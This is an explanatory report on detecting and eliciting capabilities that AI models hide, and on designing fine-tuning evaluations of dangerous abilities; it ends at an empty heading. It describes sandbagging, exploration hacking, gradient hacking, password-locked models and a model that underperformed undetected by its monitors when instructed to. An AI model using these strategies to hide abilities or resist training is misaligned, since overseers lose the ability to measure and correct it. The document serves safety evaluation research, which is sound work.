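According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a model can most easily keep its success rate low enough for exploration hacking if it knows what would succeed and is very unlikely to do it by accident. For example, if evaluators reward a model for breaking into a Linux computer, and the model noticed an unreported flaw in Linux during pre-training, it can keep the flaw secret by never using it. A model that doesn't know what will work has a harder time, because it may stumble on a good approach while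 trying to fail. Exploration hacking is therefore most practical for abilities a model already has, which are the ones evaluators most need to find.

RL can also fail to remove sandbagging even when the model isn't strategically resisting. According to a framework published in 2026 by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, RL removes sandbagging only if training includes tasks on which the model sandbags, and the model sometimes slips and does better. The slip must then change the score, the score must change the weights, and the change must carry over to other tasks. Ordinary flaws can make any of these steps fail. For instance, if evaluators use small groups and all-or-nothing scores, many groups will produce no update.

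### Tasks that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, which Redwood Research recommends as an alternative perspective, is more optimistic. According to this hypothesis, if a model that is not vastly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it, with rare exceptions.

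For example, a computer might display a blue banana only if someone hacks it. The evaluators don't know how to hack it, but they can see whether the banana appears. The hypothesis implies that if a model is able to hack the computer, they can probably train it to do so, however much it would prefer not to.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model's weights already contain the knowledge, and when a result can be checked, training can adjust the weights towards producing it. A model differs in this way from a human spy, who can do good work for an employer while staying loyal to another country, because nobody adjusts the spy's brain after every piece of work.

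The main argument against relying on training to reveal a model's abilities is that the model could resist through exploration hacking. If the model produces only failed attempts, and nobody knows what a successful one looks like, the evaluators have nothing to reward.

The hypothesis might still hold if sandbagging is too risky for the model. If it fails on purpose at a task that people can demonstrate, they can correct it with SFT, which may also change the goals it was trying to protect. It would therefore have reason to sandbag only on tasks that it was confident people could not do, even with help from other AI systems. This protection is limited because it depends on what the model believes about the evaluators, and a model that judged their abilities correctly could still sandbag safely on tasks beyond them.

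Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true. A weaker version covers only tasks that people can perform themselves, for which they can supply examples. Both versions allow exceptions, and unless evaluators can identify these in advance, they cannot be sure that a model that fails at a particular dangerous task is really unable to do it.

### How fine-tuning can fail without gradient hacking

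Clymer's Redwood Research essay is more worried about "boring failures" of SFT than about gradient hacking. It breaks the case for trusting an evaluation into separate claims. A developer may argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging in the first place. If the developer cannot show this, three things have to be true of the fine-tuning:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it would also sandbag on the training tasks.
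2. Sandbagging on the training tasks gives the model a worse training score.
3. When sandbagging gives a worse score, training removes it.

The first claim can fail because evaluators have few tasks. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. Suppose the model sandbags only on the task of colluding with other AI systems. That task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test set, where the training may have no effect on it. A random split makes the two sets similar on average, but with only ten tasks they may still differ.

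A model may also be able to tell its own text from text written by others. It could then imitate the examples faithfully during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes a whole answer itself. One proposed remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own answers, so that it cannot predict whose text comes next.

The second claim fails if the examples are worse than what the model could do in its own way. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse. RL has the same problem if human graders cannot recognise the best work.

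Redwood Research describes how much ability good examples should bring out. Let $d$ be the level of skill in the examples and $m$ the highest level at which the model can imitate them. After enough training on tasks like those in the test, the model's score $s$ should satisfy

$$s \ge \min(d, m).$$

Suppose evaluators train a model on the games of chess grandmasters. If it still plays below grandmaster level, it probably could not play that well before either. If it reaches grandmaster level, it may have been hiding superhuman ability, because the examples gave it no reason to play better. A score below the level of the examples is therefore more informative about the model's limits than one that matches them. Even a model that scores below the examples might do better with an approach that no person would use.

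On the third claim, people may not be able to obtain enough examples. If the model sandbags only rarely, correcting it will barely change the average training score, so the behaviour may persist. Clymer also considers a future model that learns continuously as it works. It might become good at learning over a month despite being trained only on shorter periods, and its developers might have no practical way to train that skill directly.

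A developer could avoid relying on these three claims by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. In January 2025, Clymer thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. The essay also says that a model that underperforms on a few tasks may get results that look odd beside its other abilities, while ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour if the model underperforms on many. This dilemma is less of a problem for the model when nobody knows how well it should do, as with a new kind of task.

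### Experiments with models built to hide abilities

Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model has an ability that prompting does not reveal, so they build models with hidden abilities and try to recover those abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested password-locked models on tasks including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one.

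On tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject also helped with others. In a talk about the study, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) reported that training on programming raised maths accuracy to about 28%, compared with about 30% from training on maths.

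The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than that model but often remained well below their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

RL recovered most of the hidden programming ability, even though the models started out performing poorly. It did worse on maths when the weak model they imitated rarely solved a problem, as expected, because RL then has few correct answers to reward.

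These password locks may have been easier to remove than ones that arise naturally. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. Roger also notes that the password-locked models had seen correct answers during training, whereas a scheming model might work out a new method of attack by general reasoning, without having seen an example of it. To imitate this, Roger suggests taking a model that is good at maths and at Welsh, training it to be bad at maths in Welsh, and checking whether evaluators can recover the ability.

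Later work broadly supports fine-tuning but does not show that it is always best. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal the abilities but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it runs, could not. They recommended fine-tuning. The 2026 paper used a different form of steering, which matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models. Evaluators who suspect that a model resists training may therefore be able to use this method instead, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

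In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), prompting did better than fine-tuning on two password-locked Mistral models. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with LoRA averaged 39% and 21%, and full SFT averaged 28% and 18%, with large differences between trials. Fine-tuning did better on a Mistral model whose knowledge researchers had suppressed by circuit breaking. Both kinds of SFT averaged at least 55%, while the worked examples gave 27%. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could have badly underestimated one of the models.

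### An auditing game

In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game (the Taylor et al. study mentioned earlier), two of the five models underperformed on purpose. The other three did not, although the red team that prepared the models could give them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. It first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activations, but it classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. One of those three was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a more capable model, so it found the copy's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

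The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. This time it classified two models correctly. By training the models, it identified the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but it wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team had trained that model on reasoning and programming tasks without improving its hacking score, and ran out of time to train it on hacking itself. After the game, researchers found that a single correct hacking demonstration raised its score by about 35 points.

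That gain was larger than what the model had been hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training works better for removing sandbagging than for proving it was there. They recommend that developers train directly on the tasks they want to test.

The experiment was small, and both sandbagging models were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the abilities of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their own goals.

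### Models that withstood RL

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models built to resist RL could do so. The most resistant programming model passed about 20% of test cases when holding back and about 65% otherwise. RL did not noticeably improve the lower figure, but it did get a less resistant version to stop holding back. Another model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell during RL, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

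SFT on full records of how to work through a task, called traces, quickly recovered the ability. Ten training steps raised the biology model's accuracy from 80% to 98%. About 100 steps brought the most resistant programming model back to its normal level, even though the traces came from a smaller model. The models could also be detected in other ways, such as with an AI monitor. Given only their final outputs, it could usually distinguish them from models that really were weak.

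The study shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that current models do it of their own accord. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. The models mainly lacked a tendency to act on that reasoning.

Recovery by SFT is encouraging only for tasks that someone can demonstrate. Jang and colleagues treat it as a basic check, because full examples may not exist for the abilities evaluators care about most. Roger expects sandbagging to be easy to prevent in models below human level, and perhaps in models near it, but extremely hard to prevent in superhuman models. Roger hopes developers will solve alignment before they have to depend on preventing sandbagging in superhuman models.

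### Could a model steer SFT?

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a forum post, uses research on tamper resistance to argue that gradient hacking would be hard for current models. It considers a power-seeking model that wants to be deployed and knows that evaluators will use SFT to look for dangerous abilities. To hide them, the model would need weights that resist the training. Nobody has observed a model doing this, but people have deliberately tried to produce such weights.

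TAR, the tamper-resistance method described earlier, optimises the weights directly for resistance, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could still undo it. Its developers controlled the training process, whereas a model can influence only its outputs and internal activations. The post argues that if people with so much more control cannot find resistant weights, a model of roughly human ability probably cannot either.

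This argument has a gap. Let $R_M$ be the greatest resistance that a model could give itself, $R_D$ the greatest that a developer could give it, and $\hat R_D$ the greatest that developers have achieved so far. The post gives good reason to think that

$$R_M \le R_D,$$

but experiments have measured only $\hat R_D$, which may be well below $R_D$. The argument therefore also assumes that a model would not be much better than specialist researchers at finding resistant weights.

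The post acknowledges that tamper-resistance methods may improve. It also notes that researchers usually apply them at the end of training, while a model might develop its own goals earlier. Filtering the pre-training data gives much more lasting resistance, but a model could not use it to hide an ability it already has.

Bakman and colleagues' sabotaged models, discussed earlier, show that weights can determine what a later training step does. But the people who designed these models had full control of the weights, and the sabotaged Llama mostly stayed safe when the training data changed. A model would face the same difficulty if it did not know which examples evaluators would use. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt to construct an example of gradient hacking by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

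Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how far training can be reversed. One argued that ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning, in which the right new evidence can undo the effect of any earlier evidence. If so, a model that cannot choose its training data would have little power to resist. Another objected that common training methods can settle into states that are hard to leave, as a liquid does when it crystallises.

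Commenters also worried that a model might use exploration hacking during RL to reach a state that later SFT could not easily change. For example, it might acquire a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and evaluators would have to know the trigger to train the behaviour away.

Redwood Research describes a cruder form of gradient hacking that would not require a model to predict changes to its own weights. A model might sandbag unless a task looked like something evaluators would have examples for. SFT could then teach it which tasks to treat as exceptions, and it would continue to sandbag on the rest. This could spoil a test in which evaluators trained the model on harmless tasks and tested it on dangerous ones, but not a test whose questions came from the same random split as the training examples.

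## Designing a fine-tuning evaluation

A fine-tuning evaluation estimates how well a particular adversary with a particular budget could train a model to perform a given task. If evaluators leave the adversary or budget vague, they can get almost any result, because more training usually raises the score. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the field has no standard procedure for these tests and warns that developers could therefore game them with superficial safeguards. Evaluators have to assemble their own procedure from separate pieces of research.

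### Matching the test to the access

The adversary's access largely decides whether evaluators need to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task or can simply prompt a helpful-only version.

| Adversary's access | Prompting a helpful-only model | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Enough, if the testers' prompts and tools are at least as good as the adversary's | Optional, as a safety margin |
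| Fine-tuning API | Not enough | Needed, under the checks that customers face |
| Open weights | Not enough | Needed, without restrictions, alongside other ways of altering the model |
| Stolen weights | Not enough, if theft is plausible | Needed, without restrictions, at the thief's likely budget |
| A position inside the training process | Not enough | Needed, without restrictions; an AI insider also calls for an agent test |

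The first row applies only if the model is not sandbagging. If it might be, evaluators have a reason to fine-tune it even when outsiders can only write prompts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two options for a model that can sandbag: find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound based on results without sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, so this result does not show that it tends to do so without being told.

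A test designed for the first row can mislead people who apply its results to the other rows. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It assumed an adversary who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can only query a company's service. It measured what each model knows, how well it resists persistent attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, but resistance improved in only some.

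A model's resistance matters a great deal against an adversary who can only prompt it, but someone who holds the weights can train most of it away. Some of the resistance also comes from outside the weights. Jin and colleagues found that filters in the companies' services silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. Their comparison includes models from DeepSeek, which has published the weights of several of its models. For a downloaded copy, the scores for knowledge and for the usability of answers would still be informative, but the resistance score would not.

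### Adversary, budget and threshold

Evaluators should record the attack budget in several units before they start. Researchers have measured the size of attacks in tokens, training steps, computing power and human effort, which makes their results hard to compare. The units can also give very different impressions of how resistant a model is, since thousands of training steps may take only minutes.

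An evaluation should record the number and quality of training examples separately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining data would hinder an attacker. Evaluators can account for this by running the test twice, once with data that anyone could collect and once with expert-written examples. If only the second test reaches a dangerous score, the developer knows that the model's safety depends on attackers not having such examples.

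Evaluators also have to set the threshold before they see the results, or they will be tempted to put it just above the model's score. Shah and colleagues describe setting a level of capability at which misuse could occur and tying it to a specific test score. OpenAI does something similar with its "indicative thresholds".

A threshold is useful only if the grading is accurate. In the FUSE study, three human experts agreed closely with one another, and the AI judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as they did, but its scores were 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. Evaluators can use a judge like this to tell which of two models is worse, but they would have to calibrate it against experts before using it to decide whether either model had crossed the threshold.

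### Choosing the training and dividing the data

Evaluators usually need to remove refusals first, so that later gains reflect greater skill rather than fewer refusals. The choice between SFT and RL then depends on whether people can supply good answers or only recognise them. Many dangerous tasks have some decent examples and a reliable way to check results, so evaluators can start with SFT and then switch to RL. An attacker with enough money could do the same, so evaluators who test only one method need to justify that choice based on the attacker's resources.

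Evaluators should split the data into three sets: one for training the model, one for choosing among training methods and settings, and one for the final score. The second set is easy to forget. If evaluators instead try 40 settings on the final questions and report the best result, part of that result is luck, even though the model never trained on those questions.

Near-duplicate tasks, such as two hacking exercises built around the same flaw, must go in the same set, whether training or test. The two sets should also be similar enough that a sandbagging model can't tell training tasks from test tasks. Evaluators can meet both conditions by grouping similar tasks into families and randomly assigning each whole family to one set.

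### Searching for the strongest result

A single fine-tuning run says little about the most an attacker could achieve. Attacks differ in their training method, data, number of steps and learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Suppose that 5% of the possible settings work well and evaluators pick settings at random. The chance that they find at least one good setting in $k$ tries is

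$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 tries and 87% for 40. Software that learns from earlier tries can do better than random choice.

*TamperBench* reports each model's harm score after the most successful attack, which is the worst case, and its average score over all the malicious attacks, which gives an idea of how much searching an attacker would need to do. A model is not safe if one attack in nine succeeds against it, because attackers who find that attack can share it. But its developer has more time to respond than if all nine succeeded.

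Evaluators should also repeat the most successful runs with different random seeds and report both the strongest result and the spread.

The trained model then needs a check of its general ability. To save computing power, TamperBench used only 560 questions from a general-knowledge exam, and it allowed a loss of no more than 10%. The short exam was a reasonable stand-in for wider tests, because when a model lost at least 10% on it, its scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

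The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. When the researchers relaxed it to 20%, harm scores rose further, with marked jumps for two small Qwen models. They also acknowledge that a successful attack may not require the model to keep its general ability. An attacker who wants a hacking tool, for example, will not mind if the model loses unrelated knowledge. The limit mainly screens out models that comply with every request but know very little, so evaluators need it less if their test measures the dangerous skill directly and accurately.

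Testers should give the original model the best prompts and tools they can devise, or fine-tuning will seem to add more than it does. If the developer plans to argue that its model adds little to what is already available, testers should also give rival models the same training, data and search for good settings as the developer's model. OpenAI did not do this in its gpt-oss study. To tell whether training revealed a skill the model already had or taught it, testers also need a control model known to lack the skill.

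### Effort, margins and repeat tests

A score at a single budget doesn't show what an attacker with a slightly larger one could do, so a plot of the score against effort is more useful. If the curve has flattened well below the threshold, a somewhat larger budget probably won't change the conclusion. If it is still rising at the end of the test, the final score depends mostly on when the evaluators stopped.

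OpenAI already presents some of its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra this way. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. The same kind of plot would work for fine-tuning, with the budget measured in examples or dollars instead of attempts.

The result also needs a margin, because attackers may work harder than the evaluators and will have better methods later. OpenAI says it regards any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Shah and colleagues recommend compensating for attackers' greater effort by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with weaker ones. In a fine-tuning test, evaluators could similarly have more money,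 better data or more time than the adversary is likely to have. They can also add points to the final score. Neither method is exact, but a stated margin is easier to criticise than a general assurance that the company has accounted for uncertainty.

Finally, the evaluators should say which changes would make the result out of date. OpenAI's framework applies to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, including enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues list changes to post-training, as well as material changes to the model's training data, architecture, tool use, agent abilities and release method.

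These lists mostly cover changes made by the developer. An evaluation can also go out of date because somebody else publishes a better training method or a large set of good training examples. OpenAI says it monitors such developments and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Nobody can withdraw published weights if a later evaluation gives a worse result, so the first evaluation should leave a larger safety margin for an open model.

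### A worked example: cheating at crosswords

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, and the organisers of an online cryptic crossword league worry that people will use it to cheat. The figures in this example are invented.

The organisers decide in advance that a free model able to solve 60% of their clues would be a serious problem. The adversary is a hobbyist programmer with $500, a month of evenings and an archive of 5,000 published clues with answers. Since the adversary will have the weights, the evaluation should include fine-tuning without restrictions, as shown in the table of access.

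The evaluators use 4,000 clues for training, 400 for choosing settings and 600 for the final test. They keep all the clues by one setter in the same group, because setters have favourite tricks. Answers are easy to check automatically, so they use SFT on the published answers and then RL.

The $500 has to cover the hobbyist's failed runs as well. At $25 a run, it pays for 20. The evaluators try 100, because many hobbyists may attempt this and the most successful could publish their settings. They give an existing open model exactly the same treatment. The scores on the final test are:

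| Method | New model | Existing open model |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompts and tools | 31% | 29% |
| SFT | 44% | 41% |
| SFT, then RL | 52% | 47% |

The best version of the new model has lost 2 points on a general-knowledge exam, so the training has not damaged it much. The evaluators also repeat the best method with fewer clues. The score still rises by 4 points with each doubling of the clues, from 44% after training on 1,000 to 48% after 2,000 and 52% after 4,000.

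With 600 test clues, the 95% margin of error on a score of 52% is about 4 points. The evaluators guess that next year's methods will be worth as much as two more doublings of the data, or 8 points. Their upper bound is therefore

$$C = 52 + 4 + 8 = 64.$$

This is above the organisers' threshold of 60%, so the evaluators cannot conclude that the model is safe for the league. They report that a hobbyist with $500 and 4,000 clues could probably get the model to solve about 52% of new clues, and that better methods could plausibly raise this above 60% within a year. They will repeat the test if anyone publishes a much larger collection of clues. The 8 points added for better methods are the weakest part of the calculation, and the evaluators list them separately so that readers can substitute their own figure. A reader who expects no progress in methods would get a bound of 56% and could conclude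 that the model is safe for the league.

A prompt-only test would have given 31%, or about 35% with its margin of error, and the organisers would have stopped worrying.

After the same fine-tuning, the new model scores 5 points higher than the existing one, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so its release may add little to what cheats can already do. If the evaluators had fine-tuned the new model but only prompted the existing one, the difference would have been 23 points. The developer could reasonably publish the weights on this evidence, but the organisers would still need to deal with cheating.

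### The cost of testing

A common objection is that developers release models too often to fine-tune each one for every danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that testing every possible attack takes too much compute, and that nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary to test and which are redundant.

A limited search can be affordable. TamperBench's nine kinds of attack, with 40 settings each, make 360 runs. At $50 a run, the average cost of the attacks by Murphy and colleagues on commercial models, the search costs $18,000. If a run on a very large model costs $5,000, the same search costs $1.8 million. Evaluators could instead search on a smaller model from the same family and try only the ten best settings on the large one, for $50,000 plus the cost of the smaller search. However, the best settings for the small model may not be the best for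 the large one, and TamperBench searched separately for every model to avoid depending on such choices.

Testing with prompts first can save money. If prompting alone takes the model past the threshold, the developer does not need to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning, the more expensive test, is necessary only when the prompted score is low and the developer wants to rely on that score.

OpenAI divides its evaluations in a similar way. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and adds slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when its safety advisers want more evidence. A fine-tuning test could belong to either group, depending on how much of it the developer can automate. But if developers skip deep dives on models with low automated scores, the models that most need a fine-tuning test may never get one.

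Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, with a third-party audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard protocols for those that match them, and simplified evaluation for those well below. Scaling the effort this way is a sensible use of limited resources if the developer judges the model's position by what it can do after fine-tuning, because a model that looks well below the frontier when prompted could rank higher once trained for one task.

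Specialists' time adds to these costs, for evaluators as well as attackers, so the budget should include it.

### Letting outsiders test

Outside evaluators often have only the access of an ordinary customer. They cannot fine-tune a closed model unless the company allows it, and they usually cannot get an open model until it is released, when a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

The proposal mentioned earlier, in which outsiders submit data and settings while the developer keeps the weights, would remove much of this obstacle. A company that has run a fine-tuning API already has most of what it needs. It would have to switch off its usual screening of training data for these jobs, since the test requires data that looks harmful.

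For this arrangement to produce a trustworthy result, the evaluators would need enough fine-tuning jobs to search for good settings. They would also need the training logs and copies of the model saved at several stages, so that they can plot the score against effort. They should keep the final test questions private as far as possible, although a developer that hosts the model can see whatever they send it. To check that the developer ran the job as requested, they could put some invented facts in the training data and ask the tuned model about them.

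Even then, the evaluators could use only the training methods the developer's software supports. They could not merge the model with another, delete some of its weights or alter its internal activations. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight systems require full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have it. Submitting fine-tuning jobs is therefore a good solution for a model with a fine-tuning API, but only a partial one for a model whose weights will become public.

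A developer that plans to publish weights could also offer a fine-tuning API to a limited group first. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that the developer would have little reason to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the model after release. But users who know the developer is watching may behave better than they would with a private copy.

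Independence is useful inside a company too. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. They suggest using either a separate internal team or external partners.

Companies' public commitments on outside testing leave them a lot of discretion. OpenAI's framework says that if the company decides a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, an overview page, says the company will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Neither phrase gives outside evaluators a right to test a model or fine-tune it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities, and to recommend security controls for the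 riskier tests.

### What frameworks and codes require

OpenAI's framework contains one of the clearest company statements on fine-tuning. Its evaluations are meant to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from the model, so OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. It also says testers should tailor these measures to the expected access, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

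This principle underlies the table of access but explicitly covers only one row. OpenAI doesn't say whether the possibility of theft calls for fine-tuning, or how testers should treat a fine-tuning API, although enabling one can trigger a new assessment. It also sets no minimum for examples, computing power or runs, so a developer could train a model once on a small dataset and truthfully claim to have fine-tuned it. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the document for saying almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, which leaves readers to judge them from the reports on individual models.

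OpenAI included this idea in its policy early on, writing in a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that fine-tuning and other enhancements for a particular field "may better elicit model capabilities". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on compliance with California's AI law and the EU code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

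Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Its protocols are meant to detect when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous capability, at any stage of its lifecycle. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but found that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This matters particularly for fine-tuning tests, because their results depend heavily on choices that outsiders cannot see, such as the training data and when to stop training.

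Many companies have no written policy on elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 companies' policies covered accountability but only seven covered elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

The EU code's requirement to match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors is firmer, but how hard it is to meet depends heavily on which actors count as relevant. A company that considers only novices will have a much easier test than one that considers a professional team that might publish a modified model for novices to download.

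According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the model's legal provider under EU rules once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A business that fine-tunes an open model for security work might therefore take on duties of its own, depending on how regulators interpret "significantly".

Tse and colleagues make the most direct demand, calling worst-case fine-tuning tests a "necessary step" for an open-weight release. In their framework's lowest risk category, where developers may publish the weights with only standard precautions, the remaining risk must be acceptable for maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. They also list other changes that developers should test, including pruning, merging and distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs).

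Tse and colleagues set no budgets, which is a weakness. Their well-resourced actor has resources comparable to a developer's, which could mean anything from a few thousand dollars of training to many millions. They are also lenient towards closed models, which they say evaluators can judge as the provider intends them to run, with refusals and monitoring in place. That is reasonable for customers who can only write prompts, but it leaves out people who steal the model and customers who can fine-tune it.

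### What developers reported in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling and Meta tested Code World Model, but neither reported training its model to be better at dangerous tasks as part of those tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models included no tests of tampering.

For closed models, developers have mostly reported work that fits the first row of the table. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at several points during its training, including helpful-only versions, versions with safety training and the final release candidate. Testing during training can show when a dangerous ability appears, and using helpful-only versions prevents refusals from hiding it. These tests do not show what someone who stole the model could add with further training.

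OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the additional filters that protect the public service. The attackers changed only the prompts. OpenAI included some automated attackers that had played no part in the model's safety training, to see whether its resistance extended to unfamiliar attacks. These tests measure how hard it is for a customer to get harmful help, which is the right thing to test for a model that customers can only prompt.

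Astra is also a case where further elicitation would not change the main decision. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed the highest threshold for one danger, it needs fine-tuning only to test claims that the model falls below the threshold for others.

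## Handling a model made dangerous on purpose

A successful fine-tuning test leaves evaluators with a more dangerous model than existed before, along with the training data and know-how to make another. A search on the scale of TamperBench's 360 runs could leave them with hundreds of such models. Before they start training, evaluators therefore have to plan how to store, use and destroy what they make.

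### Stolen weights

How much a thief would gain from stealing a tuned model depends on whether the original is already public. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars fine-tuning gpt-oss, so stealing OpenAI's own tuned copy would save much of that money and effort. A tuned copy of a closed model would be worth more to a thief, because nobody could make one without the original.

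Someone trying to steal the dangerous model may need only a small file. In the earlier LoRA example, the correction was 0.8% of the size of the original matrix. At that ratio, a model with 120 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 120 gigabytes, and its correction just under one gigabyte. If the original model is open-weight, anyone can download it, so evaluators should guard the correction as carefully as a complete model.

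Besides keeping the files on isolated computers that few people can use, evaluators can limit how long they keep them. Suppose a secure store has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. A model kept there for five years has about a 4.9% chance of leaking, while one deleted after a month has less than a 0.1% chance. But after deleting a model, evaluators can't try new questions on it or let an outside reviewer check the result. They could delete the weaker versions as soon as they have scored them and keep the strongest until the review is over.

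### Hazardous training data

Deleting the model achieves little if the training data leaks. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Such data could be more useful to an attacker than the tuned model, because the attacker could reuse it on next year's stronger open model.

Harmless proxy tasks reduce this hazard. Training a model to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols requires no material about weapons, and the model can practise an attack on a simulated network without a real victim. Evaluators can then confine hazardous material to a small set of final test questions that only a few specialists handle.

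A model trained on proxy tasks may still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues point out that many of the skills involved are dual-use, so training for general science or cybersecurity could also produce harmful abilities. For example, a model that has learned to hack from practice exercises can also attack a real network. If the proxy tasks don't trigger refusals, evaluators could leave the model's refusal training in place, although even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it.

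Proxies make the result harder to interpret because evaluators have to extrapolate further from the test to the real danger. This is often acceptable in biology, where the hazardous material itself could help an attacker. In cybersecurity, practice exercises already resemble the real task, so using proxies loses less accuracy but also does less to make the tuned model safe.

### What to publish

Wallace and colleagues recognised that their paper might teach adversaries how to fine-tune a model for harm. They described the method only at a high level, such as their use of RL to remove refusals, and did not release the tuned weights. With those limits, they judged that the danger did not outweigh the benefits of openness.

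Publishing the findings but withholding the data and settings is reasonable, because an attacker who can run large-scale RL learns little from reading that it works. The findings may still help attackers decide where to focus, since the training improved the model's biology skills much more than its hacking skills. Withholding the data and settings also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment to check it.

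Some groups have published more. Jang and colleagues released the weights and code for their models that resist RL, including ones trained to underperform on biosecurity tasks. Releasing these weights was easier to justify than releasing OpenAI's would have been, because the training had made the models perform worse, and reversing it would mostly restore a model's earlier ability. Releasing code can be riskier. The study simulated OpenAI's biology set-up, and software that raises a model's score on such tasks could help attackers as well as evaluators.

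Published testing software, such as the Safety Gap Toolkit, lets small groups run tests they might not have been able to build themselves. But a tool can also spread a known attack, as the automated abliteration tool of late 2025 did.

Before publishing a detail, evaluators can ask whether it would save an attacker work they could not easily do alone. Scores, budgets and the number of training examples usually would not, and readers need them to judge the test. Evaluators should show hazardous datasets, working settings and tuned weights only to vetted reviewers, because these usually would save an attacker such work.

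### Keeping a tuned agent inside the test

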